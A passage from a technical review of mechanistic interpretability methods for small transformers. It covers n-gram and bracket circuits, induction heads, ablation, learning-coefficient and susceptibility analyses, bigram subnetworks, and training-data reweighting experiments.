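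### How a transformer stores n-grams

A transformer can model bigrams without using an attention head. In the sixteen-head model, the direct path from embedding to unembedding gives a score to each of the 25 million pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. The residual stream along this path has only 256 dimensions, so the model can store these scores only approximately.

Three tokens already raise a difficulty. Suppose the direct path contributes $f(b,c)$ to the score of token $c$ after the current token $b$, and a head that always attends to the preceding token $a$ contributes $g(a,c)$. The total is

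$$z_c = f(b,c) + g(a,c)$$

If a head's attention doesn't depend on the current token, replacing "live" with "keep" as the preceding word changes the score of "mind" by the same amount whether the current word is "in" or "at", though in English the effect depends on the current word. A head can represent this dependence if its attention varies with the current token, because its contribution is then a product, $A(b,a)\,g(a,c)$. If $g(\text{keep},\text{mind})$ is 5 and the head gives "keep" 0.8 of its attention from "in" and 0.05 from "at", it adds 4.0 to the score of "mind" after "keep in" and 0.25 after "keep at".

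The same head can't also store "keep at bay" without the mistakes that Elhage and colleagues found, but a second head that attends strongly from "at" can.

Longer n-grams can use both layers, so that no single head contains the whole n-gram. Take four tokens $a\,b\,c\,d$, where $d$ is likely only after all of the first three. At the position of $c$, a layer-0 head attends to $b$ and adds information about it. A layer-1 head can then form its query from $b$ and $c$ together, attend to $a$, and raise the score of $d$. The layer-0 head may supply the same kind of information for hundreds of other phrases. Removing it would worsen predictions for all of them, while removing the layer-1 head would affect only the phrases it completes.

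### Labelling heads by the text they affect

To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average and measured the loss on 100,000 samples of training text. For each head they kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, along with the head's attention at that point. They then sorted these tokens automatically, trying four classes in a fixed order:

1. **Induction patterns.** The token completes a run that occurred earlier in the text, and the head attends where a previous-token or induction head should.
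2. **Bracket patterns.** The token closes something that an earlier token opened, and everything between them nests correctly. The class includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" or "Why … ?".
3. **Skip n-grams.** The token completes an entry on a preset list, such as "prevent … from".
4. **N-grams.** The run from the most attended token to the predicted token occurs at least twice among the cases.

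This method found the bracket heads. The bracket class covered 98 per cent of the tokens for head 1:5, 43.2 per cent for 1:3 and 23.4 per cent for 0:7. Inspection by hand confirmed the result, and many of the unexplained tokens for 0:7 looked like brackets that the automatic test had missed. The two layer-1 heads attend mainly to the opening token, but 0:7 spreads its attention widely, so its attention pattern would not have shown that it was a bracket head.

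Ablation's great advantage here is that it needs no prior idea of what a head does. Naming the heads does depend on such ideas. Wang and colleagues had already set aside the previous-token and induction heads using attention scores, and they compiled the phrasal verbs on the skip n-gram list by looking through the affected tokens. A head can also qualify for the last class very easily, because the class requires only two occurrences and sets no minimum attention or limit on length. A head could therefore qualify while doing something that nobody has thought of.

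The 1,000 tokens are also a tiny selection, drawn from about 100 million positions if every sample fills the model's context. They show what a head does where it matters most, which may differ from what it does most of the time.

### How the refined coefficient separates the heads

Wang and colleagues also estimated the refined local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains one head's weights, for each of the sixteen heads throughout training. They grouped the resulting curves with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters by distance. The clusters matched the types of head, because heads of the same type had curves that were similar in height and shape and turned at similar times. The final values alone would not have been enough to group the heads confidently.

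In layer 1, the induction and bracket heads ended with low coefficients, and the other multigram heads ended with higher ones. Among the multigram heads, the coefficient rose with the number of different n-grams among a head's 1,000 tokens. This makes sense if storing many unrelated phrases constrains more combinations of weights than following one rule does.

The curves and the labels come from quite different measurements, so their agreement is good evidence that the multigram heads have something in common. It is weaker evidence for this coefficient, because a simpler measure, the sum of the loss's curvatures over a head's weights, also separated the clusters. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer's head, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

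Induction heads were expected to have higher coefficients on program code than on the ordinary training text, because code repeats itself so much, and heads that store phrases rare in code were expected to have lower ones. Both predictions held. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical coefficients on the training text, but 1:6 had the higher one on code. The curves on code also suggested that 1:7 had formed several thousand steps before 1:6, and ablating each head in turn gave the same order.

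The output of a one-layer model was the most useful choice of data. Such a model can predict only simple n-grams, so a head's coefficient on its output indicates how much information the head encodes about them. From about step 6,500, the layer-0 multigram heads encoded less about simple n-grams relative to what they encoded about ordinary text. This was unexpected because ablation had shown that these heads mainly handled n-grams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggested that the layer-0 heads were shifting from simple n-grams to supporting the heads in layer 1.

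### From separate heads to a bracket circuit

Ablations at step 8,500 and at the end of training support this idea. At the earlier step, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, brackets had replaced these words on its list. The phrase "years ago" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0, while 0:0 kept "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago".

Wang and colleagues used path patching to test whether the two layers work together, since a change of role doesn't show this by itself. On artificial sentences with parentheses, they replaced the output of the layer-0 multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. The loss rose on nested parentheses, starting at about the point in training when they expected the layer-0 heads to change roles. On unnested parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training. Apparently, head 1:5 can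 match a simple pair by itself but relies on the layer-0 heads to keep track of nesting.

They call the wider arrangement the multigram circuit and believe its bracket part is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a model trained on natural language. The evidence for the bracket part is strong because it combines a prediction about timing with an intervention on one connection. But it covers the layer-0 multigram heads only as a group, so it doesn't show which of them 1:5 needs.

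The evidence for ordinary n-grams is weaker, consisting mainly of composition scores and the phrases that moved between layers. The scores between layer-0 and layer-1 multigram heads fell while the model was learning n-grams and rose together while the induction heads were forming. This is consistent with a shared circuit, but nobody has traced a phrase like "Chamber of Commerce" through it. Brackets are the least typical n-grams because they follow a rule. Head 1:5 attends to the opening bracket, so someone could easily have written a score for that behavior.

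### Counting transitions within a text

It is hard to say what an n-gram circuit in a language model should compute, because nobody knows the best way to predict English. Artificial tasks avoid this problem. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Every sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. These n-gram statistics are specific to one sequence, unlike the phrases that a model stores in its weights.

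If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ counts all earlier transitions from $i$, and $k$ is the number of symbols. Take the sequence A B A C A B B A. The last A has three predecessors, followed by B, C and B. The best estimates for the next symbol are therefore 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A. A model that only counted single symbols would favour A, which makes up half of the sequence.

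A *statistical induction head* carries out this count. The first layer marks each position with the symbol before it, as in the ordinary induction circuit. The second-layer head then divides its attention equally among all the positions marked A. In the example, it gives a third to each of positions 2, 4 and 6. Copying the symbols there gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, which are the observed frequencies without the ones added in the formula. Because the final softmax exponentiates its input, one such head can only approximate the ideal rule, but the trained models came close.

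The attention patterns started out uniform and changed as this account requires. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The model's predictions began as uniform guesses, then followed single-symbol frequencies, then shifted rapidly to transition frequencies. Edelman and colleagues found signs that the single-symbol stage delays the final one. When they trained on chains for which single-symbol frequencies were useless, the model learned the right solution sooner, even when tested on the original chains.

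*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this work assumes unlimited training data and doesn't test how the model performs when the distribution of chains changes. The amount of training data strongly affects which circuit forms.

### A circuit through the feed-forward blocks

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, drew their training sequences from a fixed set of $K$ chains, each with ten symbols. A model can then either estimate the transitions from the sequence, or work out which of the $K$ chains it is reading and recall that chain's transitions from its weights. With 128 chains, recall approaches its best performance after about 100 symbols, while estimation becomes comparable only after about 10,000.

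Either strategy can use single-symbol frequencies or transitions, which gives four possible solutions. Gibson and colleagues calculated the ideal predictions for each and found that their two-layer transformer nearly always resembled one of the four. With fewer than about 94 chains, it memorised them. With more, it first learned to estimate transitions from the sequence, then switched to memorising unless there were more than roughly 7,000 chains, a limit the researchers inferred by extrapolation.

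Each layer of this model has one attention block and one feed-forward block. To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues drew the model as a graph with 23 connections, treating the attention blocks' queries and keys separately. They replaced the signal on each connection, one at a time, with its average over 512 sequences, and kept the connections whose replacement changed the predictions most. They then removed all the others together, and tried adding or deleting single connections to see whether the remaining circuit was sufficient and had no unnecessary parts.

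The model that estimated transitions contained a statistical induction head. The head's queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first feed-forward block, although an induction head doesn't need one. Composition scores measure only the direct link between two heads, so a search that relies on them would miss much of a connection that passes through a nonlinear block.

The memorising circuit is stranger. The first attention layer again retrieves the previous symbol, and the first feed-forward block turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer spreads its attention widely and averages these vectors over the sequence. The second feed-forward block uses the average and the current symbol to predict the next one:

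$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

The first feed-forward block is essential here. A sequence that repeats A A B B and one that repeats A B are both half A and half B. If $\lambda$ were a sum of one vector for the previous symbol and another for the current one, its average would be the same for both sequences, and the model couldn't distinguish them. A nonlinear block can give the pair "A then A" its own vector.

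Gibson and colleagues confirmed the role of the average by patching. When they moved the average from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the model predicted according to the first chain. Someone looking only for sharp attention patterns would probably have dismissed the second attention layer, because its widely spread attention looks like that of an inactive head.

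The known solutions helped to identify each circuit, but good predictions alone don't show which circuit a model uses. Gibson and colleagues also forced the second attention layer to attend uniformly, which rules out an induction head. The model still learned to predict well on new chains when its residual stream was about as wide as the number of possible transitions. Two different circuits can therefore reach the same optimal solution.

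### Bigram subnetworks

A more direct approach is to specify the n-gram behaviour and search for the weights that produce it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, did this for bigrams in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They froze the model and trained a mask $M$ with one entry per weight. The entries began as fractions and ended as 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). Training minimised

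$$\operatorname{CE}\big(P,\;\text{model}_M\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the bigram probabilities $P$ and the masked model's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping weights. The mask never removed the embeddings, the unembedding or the normalisation weights.

In Pythia 1B, the token-by-token losses of a subnetwork with only 0.17 per cent of the other weights had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full model. In models of every size, larger subnetworks did slightly better, up to about 10 million weights.

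Most of the bigram subnetworks' weights were in feed-forward blocks, with the largest share in the first block. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, attention layers held 17.9 per cent of the subnetwork. By contrast, the sixteen-head model has no feed-forward blocks and can send bigrams along the direct path. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer of the larger models turns activations away from the current token and towards the next one, and that the bigram subnetworks reproduce this turn.

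Removing the bigram subnetwork tests whether the full model uses it. Doing so damaged the model about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the model's overall predictions, and the model then repeated one common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same blocks had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, 38.0 per cent of the bigram subnetwork lay inside the larger set, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance.

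The subnetwork is clearly important to the model, but these results don't show that its function is to predict bigrams. If the first layer prepares activations for later layers, damage there would ruin all predictions, including those that depend on long contexts. The overlap is also less surprising because, when Chang and Bergen allowed the second set very few weights, its predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's, so both searches were optimizing for nearly the same target.

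Training a mask may also create the behaviour it seems to find. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high bigram correlations even in models with random weights, particularly when they inserted trained embeddings and unembeddings. The ablation results are therefore stronger evidence than the mask's success in reproducing bigrams.

### What each method assumed

| Method | Choices made in advance | Result for n-grams |
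|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | The attention pattern to look for | N-gram heads remain as the heads that fit no pattern |
| Composition scores | A formula for direct links between heads | Links between multigram heads in the two layers |
| Ablating heads | The heads and a sample of text | Lists of the text that depends on each head |
| Ablating connections | A task with known solutions, and a threshold | The circuits for Markov chains |
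| Probing classifiers | The exact statistic to predict | Whether activations contain that statistic |
| Trained masks | The complete set of target predictions | A small set of weights that can produce them |
| Refined coefficient | The heads, the data and the number of clusters | Groups of heads that develop alike |
| Susceptibilities | The heads, the datasets and six kinds of token | A division between multigram and induction heads |

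Researchers must specify an n-gram statistic before they can use probing classifiers, such as those of Akyürek and colleagues, or trained masks. These methods can therefore test only n-gram circuits that someone has already proposed.

The case for susceptibilities is better, because the calculation uses no labels. But Baker and colleagues interpret the result using six classes of token, and none is specifically for n-grams. Word parts and word endings cover some n-grams, but there is no class for phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce". The method separates the multigram heads from the induction circuit, but it doesn't show which phrases those heads store or how the heads combine.

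Ablating heads comes closest to finding n-gram heads without a score, since it produces a list of phrases that nobody had to guess. However, it tests one head at a time and gives little information about connections between heads. In the bracket case, the refined coefficient pointed to a change in the layer-0 heads that ablation had not revealed, and path patching then tested the connection. The most convincing n-gram circuit in the sixteen-head model, the one for brackets, therefore took several methods to find and test.

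### Planting an n-gram circuit

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by hiding a circuit in a model and asking others to find it. They would freeze all of the trained sixteen-head model except one head in each layer. They would then continue training it on ordinary text mixed with a few hundred invented four-token phrases, each with an ending that no shorter run of tokens predicts. If the loss on those endings fell, the change that caused it would have to be in the two unfrozen heads.

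Separate teams would each apply one method to the resulting model, without access to the original model or the list of phrases. They would receive a large sample of text containing the phrases and would have to name both the heads and the phrases. Some of the models should be controls, trained the same way on text without invented phrases. A team guessing at random would pick the right pair of heads one time in 64. Varying how often the phrases occur would show how common an n-gram must be for a method to detect it.

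Scores on repeated random tokens should fail this test. Ablation should find the phrases if they are among the most affected tokens, but a frozen head that supplies information to the two trained heads might also seem to store them. The endings of the invented phrases should have similar patterns of susceptibilities across the sixteen heads, but rare phrases might account for too little variance to appear in any of the largest components. Training only two heads may store the phrases more neatly than ordinary training does, so a method that fails here is unlikely to find natural n-gram circuits.

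## Whether a principal component is a circuit

A principal component is a set of loadings on heads and scores on tokens. A circuit consists of heads and the connections between them, which together carry out a computation, so a decomposition that picks out the right heads may not have found a circuit. Baker and colleagues write that their method "finds the induction circuit", which could mean anything from a group of heads that respond alike to a complete mechanism.

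### The case for calling it a circuit

Baker and colleagues borrow a definition from condensed matter physics, in which a system's internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside disturbances. If one region of a material always responds as a unit, a physicist can treat it as a structure before knowing how its atoms interact. By the same reasoning, heads that respond alike to changes in the data belong to one structure.

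There is also a reason to expect the heads of a circuit to respond alike. In the "Morvath" example, damage to the previous-token head weakens the mark at the first "vath", and damage to the induction head weakens the match with that mark. Either kind of damage makes the model worse at predicting the second "vath", so the same text constrains the weights of both heads. Their susceptibilities should therefore rise and fall together.

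PC2 fits this expectation in all four training runs, even though the circuit's heads are numbered differently in each. It also links the heads to a kind of text. Prefix-matching scores find induction heads only because someone decided to test for repetition, whereas PC2 was calculated without such a test.

### Labels, variance and standardising

Baker and colleagues already knew which heads to look for. They compared PC2 with labels that Wang and colleagues had assigned using attention scores and ablation, and they included the induction pattern as one of their six kinds of token. Without this knowledge, they would have had only a list of five heads and a mixed sample of tokens. PC3 matched the bracket heads more loosely, which shows that interpretation is harder when the labels fit less well.

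The labels didn't affect the decomposition, but the comparison can't show whether a researcher without the labels would have recognised the circuit from PC2.

The labels are also less certain than they appear in the comparison, because the current-token head may not belong to the induction circuit. PC2 therefore either groups one wrong head with the circuit in every run or picks out a member that earlier methods had left in doubt.

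PC2's small share of the variance is a weaker objection, since a circuit can appear in the differences between heads without appearing in the large response they share. But the small share makes PC2 vulnerable to estimation errors. PC2 accounts for 0.39 per cent of the variance in layer 1, so an error of less than 1 per cent of the total variance could be larger than the whole component if it affected some heads more than others.

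The result also depends on how researchers prepare the matrix. In an appendix to *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet report that the circuit stands out less clearly if they don't standardise each head's values. Without that step, layer-0 heads have positive loadings on PC2 and layer-1 heads have negative ones. Their matrix contains all sixteen heads, whereas Baker and colleagues decomposed each layer separately, so part of the difference may come from analysing the layers together.

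Standardising also changes what the signs mean. Wang and Murfet point out that before standardising, the average susceptibility for induction patterns is positive for every head. The induction heads differ from the others in the size of this value. Anyone who read the raw signs the way Baker and colleagues read the standardised ones would conclude that induction heads suppress induction.

### When the true patterns are not orthogonal

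Circuits, like patterns in language, need not be orthogonal, but the four-by-four example from earlier hid the problem this causes. Its two head patterns, $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$, happened to be orthogonal, so the decomposition recovered both. Changing the second pattern to $(1,1,1,-1)$ and leaving everything else as it was gives

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&2&4\\ -4&-4&-4&-2\\ 4&4&4&2\\ -2&-2&-2&-4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3\\-3\\3\\-3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1\\-1\\1\\1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

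The columns still have mean zero and equal spread. The two head patterns now have an inner product of 2, so they can't both be principal components. The decomposition returns

$$v_1 \approx (0.51,\,0.51,\,0.51,\,0.46), \qquad v_2 \approx (0.26,\,0.26,\,0.26,\,-0.89)$$

with 92.7 and 7.3 per cent of the variance. PC1 is close to the shared pattern because that pattern is so much larger. PC2 is a mixture, about 0.58 times the pattern $(1,1,1,-1)$ minus 0.31 times the shared one. It makes head 4 look more than three times as important as the others, although all four heads take an equal part in the second pattern. The token scores on PC2 are distorted too. They are −1.98, −1.37, 1.37 and 1.98, where the true pattern gives all four tokens the same size.

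A similar distortion may affect the real model. In layer 1, PC1 loads almost equally on all eight heads, so the loadings of every other component must add up to nearly zero. Suppose the true second pattern involved only the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, with a loading of 1 on each and 0 on the six multigram heads. Subtracting the average of 0.25 makes it orthogonal to a uniform PC1:

$$(0,0,0,0,0,0,1,1) \;\longrightarrow\; (-0.25,\dots,-0.25,\;0.75,\;0.75)$$

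The six multigram heads would then have negative loadings without taking part in the pattern. Baker and colleagues take these heads' negative loadings as a sign that the heads suppress induction patterns. Some of that apparent suppression could come from the requirement that components be orthogonal.

Some of their evidence doesn't depend on orthogonality, such as the shift of the multigram heads' values on induction patterns in patents. But head 1:6 shifts the same way, so the shift doesn't separate the two groups cleanly either. The name "induction circuit" for PC2 is also more definite than their theory supports, because the theory allows them to recover only combinations of patterns.

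Other ways of factoring the matrix replace orthogonality with a different assumption, such as that each token follows only a few patterns. If the same five heads stood out under several such assumptions, their prominence would be less likely to be an artifact of the factoring method. This comparison would also show how much of the suppression is real, by testing whether the multigram heads keep their negative loadings.

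### Heads without connections

Even a principal component that groups heads perfectly doesn't show how they are connected. PC2 groups three layer-0 heads with two layer-1 heads. Each layer-0 head can affect the queries, keys or values of each layer-1 head, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible connections. The usual account of induction requires the previous-token heads to affect the keys of the induction heads. PC2 would look the same if the previous-token heads affected the queries instead, as long as the same text constrained the same heads.

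PC2 could arise even if the heads were not connected, because five heads that each handled repetitions on their own could also respond alike. A head's susceptibility comes from sampling that varies only that head's weights, so it does not directly measure how changing one head alters the effect of another.

Still, a list of heads makes the search for connections much shorter. The sixteen-head model has 192 possible connections between its layers, and PC2 reduces these to 18, few enough to test each with path patching. Some of the missing information may also be measurable in the weights. Ji and colleagues move two components of a model at once and examine the part of the change in its predictions that neither produces alone. In Pythia-1B, a measure of this joint effect tracked the results of ablating pairs of components together. The measure can show that two heads interact, but not whether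 they interact through queries, keys or values.

### Comparisons with ablation and direct effects

For the two heads that Baker and colleagues tested, 0:0 and 1:2, susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the effects of removing the head by zero ablation. If PC2 describes the computation that heads carry out, susceptibilities should have some relation to those effects.

As an example of what ablation misses, they show a passage from a legal opinion in which the susceptibilities for head 1:4 are visibly higher on repeated sequences of tokens. Neither the effects of ablating that head nor the ordinary token losses show this pattern. But the low correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects is not by itself evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, because random numbers would not correlate with ablation effects either. The better evidence is that susceptibilities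 pick out the same roles in four separately trained models.

A low correlation doesn't mean that one of the measurements is wrong. In the earlier one-weight model, a token with slope $a$ and curvature $c$ has a susceptibility proportional to $-(c-1)$, whatever its slope. Suppose that ablation corresponds to moving the weight from 0 to 0.5. The token's loss then changes by

$$\Delta\ell = 0.5\,a + 0.125\,c$$

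If slopes and curvatures vary independently across tokens, each with a standard deviation of 2, the slope part of this change has a standard deviation of 1 and the curvature part only 0.25. The correlation between ablation effects and susceptibilities is then −0.24, even with perfect measurements. With steeper slopes, the correlation would be closer to zero.

The two methods are more similar than they seem. Ji and colleagues point out that changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect as patching the resulting change in its output into the original model, so each sampled version of a head is equivalent to an activation patch. A susceptibility summarises, across many such patches, how a token's loss varies with the average loss.

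The choice of heads is a more serious limitation. Wang and colleagues classed 0:0, 1:2 and 1:4 as multigram heads, so none of them belongs to the induction circuit, but the dispute is mainly about 1:6, 1:7 and the heads they depend on. Baker and colleagues could have extended the comparison to all sixteen heads with little extra computation, and a clear relation for the induction heads would strengthen their interpretation of PC2.

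They also checked whether susceptibilities were related to each head's direct effect on the output. For each head, they averaged the susceptibilities over all occurrences of each predicted token. They compared this average with the mean of that token's row in the matrix $W_U W_O$, which connects the head's 32 internal dimensions with the vocabulary. The relations were very weak, and their slopes had inconsistent signs.

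This second comparison is much less informative than it looks. Baker and colleagues adapted the measure from work on single neurons, whose activation function usually gives the sign of an activation a meaning. The signs of an attention head's internal dimensions are arbitrary, because multiplying both $W_O$ and $W_V$ by −1 leaves their product and all the model's predictions unchanged but reverses the sign of every mean in the comparison. We would therefore expect slopes with inconsistent signs whether or not susceptibilities are related to direct effects.

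The sixteen-head model allows a better test for layer-1 heads. A layer-1 head's output goes directly to the unembedding, so a researcher can calculate how much the head raises or lowers the correct token's score in each context. If negative susceptibilities mark the tokens that a head promotes, the head should tend to raise the scores of those tokens more than the scores of others.

Until someone finds such a relation, it seems safest to treat a component as a group of heads whose weights depend on the same text. This grouping is informative about the model, and for induction it closely matches a known circuit. But heads that depend on the same text don't necessarily pass information to one another.

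### Retraining on reweighted text

*Patterning*, which Wang and Murfet presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, contains the most demanding test so far. The idea is to run the response matrix backwards. Let $dh$ be a small reweighting of the tokens and $d\mu$ the resulting change in the expected behaviour of the heads. Apart from a constant factor, linear response gives $d\mu = X^{\top}dh$. The smallest reweighting that produces a desired change is then

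$$dh = (X^{\top})^{\dagger}\,d\mu = \sum_{\sigma_\alpha>0}\frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,\big(v_\alpha^{\top}d\mu\big)\,u_\alpha$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix as far as possible when it has no ordinary inverse. Wang and Murfet chose the head pattern of PC2 as their target. Every other term then vanishes, and the reweighting is proportional to the token scores on PC2.

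Wang and Murfet calculated PC2 scores for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps, then trained new models on that text repeatedly, for up to about 20,000 steps. They multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 on tokens with a score below −2, which are mostly strong induction patterns. Tokens with a positive score kept a weight of 1, and between −2 and 0 the weight changed gradually with the score. They trained sixteen models, four with each weighting.

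With a weight of 0, prefix-matching scores stayed low and induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, the scores rose earlier than in the unweighted models and ended higher. Previous-token scores followed a similar pattern. The number of induction heads also increased with the weight. Unweighted models had one or occasionally two, and models with a weight of 4 often had three.

The attention score measurements matter here because they don't depend on susceptibilities. If PC2 were an artifact of the sampling procedure, we would not expect reweighting text by its scores to change how heads attend to random tokens.

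PC2's share of the variance was a less reliable guide. In one model from each group, it was 2.96 per cent without reweighting and 0.98 per cent with a weight of 0, which is consistent with the circuit being missing at that weight. But it was 2.88 per cent with a weight of 2 and 2.16 per cent with a weight of 4, although the heaviest weighting produced the most induction heads. This share therefore doesn't measure the strength of the circuit.

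With a weight of 0, the reweighting also changed the model's responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Every weight other than 1 raised the loss on ordinary text.

### Whether a simple rule would work as well

These experiments show that the tokens at the negative end of PC2 matter for forming induction heads. That result would be expected from the usual account of induction, without any decomposition. An induction head lowers the loss on repeated pairs that are otherwise rare, so training with no loss on those tokens does little to favor forming one. A short program could find the tokens by checking whether a pair had occurred earlier in the text and whether its second token usually follows its first.

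Such a program would probably speed up or delay induction heads in much the same way. Wang and Murfet report no models trained with weights from a rule like this, so the experiment can't show that PC2 improves on it. PC2 also requires far more computation than the rule, since measuring the susceptibilities for the experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, around 500 times as many as training the model.

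One argument for PC2 is that a researcher can write the rule only after learning about induction. The decomposition produced its token scores without any information that repetition mattered, and the same procedure could find useful text for a circuit that nobody understands yet. A graded score might also identify tokens that the rule misses, such as those in pairs that repeat only if small spelling differences are ignored.

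A fair comparison would need four groups of models, trained with the same total weight on the selected tokens. The first group's tokens would be selected by PC2 score, the second's by the rule for repeated pairs, the third's by which tokens' loss rises most when the induction heads are ablated, and the fourth's at random. If selecting by PC2 changed the prefix-matching scores more than selecting by the rule did, the PC2 scores would have to contain information about the circuit beyond repetition.

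The experiment's design also weakens the link between its success and PC2. Wang and Murfet changed the weight only of tokens with negative scores, leaving those with positive scores, many of them word endings, at their normal weight. They also took PC2 from the matrix with all sixteen heads, where it largely contrasts the two layers. Strictly, the formula then describes how to move the layers in opposite directions, for small changes around a trained model, whereas the new models started from random weights.

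The formula also works if the components aren't circuits. For any target, it returns the same reweighting however one factors the matrix. In the example with non-orthogonal patterns, the formula gives the token weights $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ for the target change $(1,1,1,-1)$. These weights produce exactly that change, even though it isn't a principal component. Successful retraining is therefore better evidence for the response matrix as a whole than for the meaning of any one component.

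### An intervention that worked by another route

The second main experiment in *Patterning* shows why a successful intervention needs careful interpretation. It uses the bracket task, which a model can learn with either of two algorithms. "Nested" checks the order of the brackets, while "Equal-Count" checks only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Strings with equal counts but the wrong order, which the training data leave out, are used to tell which algorithm a model has learned. A Nested model classifies nearly all of them correctly, and an Equal-Count model almost none.

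Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 models, then compared the three models closest to each algorithm. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and their closing brackets tend to run ahead of the opening ones. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each new dataset.

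| Training data | Intended effect on the local learning coefficient | Observed effect | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Raise it for Nested | It rose for Nested and hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | It fell for both, and much more for Nested | 0.497 |

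Both datasets moved the models towards the intended algorithm, but only the first did so for the intended reason. The almost-equal strings in the second were meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but they made Nested simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. For example, only about one random string in 200 is almost nested, but such strings made up at least 18 per cent of the first dataset.

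Someone who checked only the final accuracy would have thought the second intervention confirmed the theory behind it. The same caution applies to the induction experiment, whose result was also as expected but could have a simpler explanation than the theory. The bracket experiment uses only the difference between the responses of two kinds of model, not principal components, so it provides no evidence that PC2 is a circuit.

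### Predicting a circuit before testing it

The dispute would be easier to settle if a decomposition identified a previously unknown circuit and interventions then confirmed it. A researcher would train a new model, decompose its response matrix, and record a group of heads and the kind of text associated with them before looking at attention patterns or ablating anything. A second researcher would then patch those heads on that kind of text.

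The sixteen-head design is small enough to compare the predicted group of heads with every other group of the same shape. There are 56 ways to choose three heads from layer 0 and 28 ways to choose two from layer 1, which makes 1,568 groups shaped like the induction circuit. Patching all of them would show whether the predicted group ranks near the top. Path patching could then test whether the connections inside the group matter more than those leading out of it.

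Several results contain part of this test, but it seems nobody has yet predicted a circuit by decomposition and then confirmed it by patching. The spacing fin comes close, but it is a group of tokens, and nobody has identified the heads behind it. Gordon and colleagues also group tokens, and they left changes to the training data for later work. *Patterning in Practice* scores every training pair against a target change and retrains a reward model with the pairs weighted accordingly, but it targets the model's bias rather than a predicted circuit.

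Ji and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first using interventions to identify a bracket circuit in Pythia-1B and then comparing it with the curvature of the loss around each component's weights. Between successive snapshots of training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. Much of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared. They conclude that such measurements alone can't show which computation a change reflects. Their study doesn't decompose a response matrix, but the same limit probably applies to PC2.

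Researchers could run a smaller test now on the disputed current-token head 0:5. On repeated random tokens, they would replace the output of 0:5 with its output on another text, only where the queries of 1:6 and 1:7 read it, and measure how much worse the model predicts the repetition. The same replacement for a layer-0 multigram head would be a control. Redwood's results on a similar model suggest that the queries do use current-token heads. If only replacing 0:5 made the predictions worse, and the current-token heads in the other three runs behaved the same way, PC2 would have correctly predicted a member of the circuit. If neither replacement made the predictions worse, heads could share a component with the circuit without supplying the information it needs.

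## Whether the methods hold in larger models, and whether heads are the right unit

A researcher can patch every plausible group of heads in a model with only sixteen heads. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads in 24 layers, and each can affect the queries, keys or values of every head in the later layers. That makes about 212,000 possible connections, compared with 192 in the sixteen-head model. Pythia-1.4B also has feed-forward blocks, through which one head can affect another indirectly. It is unclear which methods still work at this size, and whether each head still has one recognisable function.

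### Clusters in place of principal components

Gordon and colleagues (ICML 2026) extended the use of susceptibilities from the sixteen-head model to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model also trained on the Pile. They drew 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of thirteen parts of the Pile, and estimated how 32 of the model's components respond to each token.

Principal component analysis suits this matrix badly. PC1 accounts for 71 per cent of the variance, and Gordon and colleagues remove it by subtracting each token's average, because it would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. A matrix with 32 columns also has at most 32 components, though it can contain many more groups of tokens. If three equally large groups lie at the points $(2,0)$, $(-1,\sqrt3)$ and $(-1,-\sqrt3)$, the variance is 2 in every direction, so the analysis does not favour any axis, even though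 the groups are completely separate.

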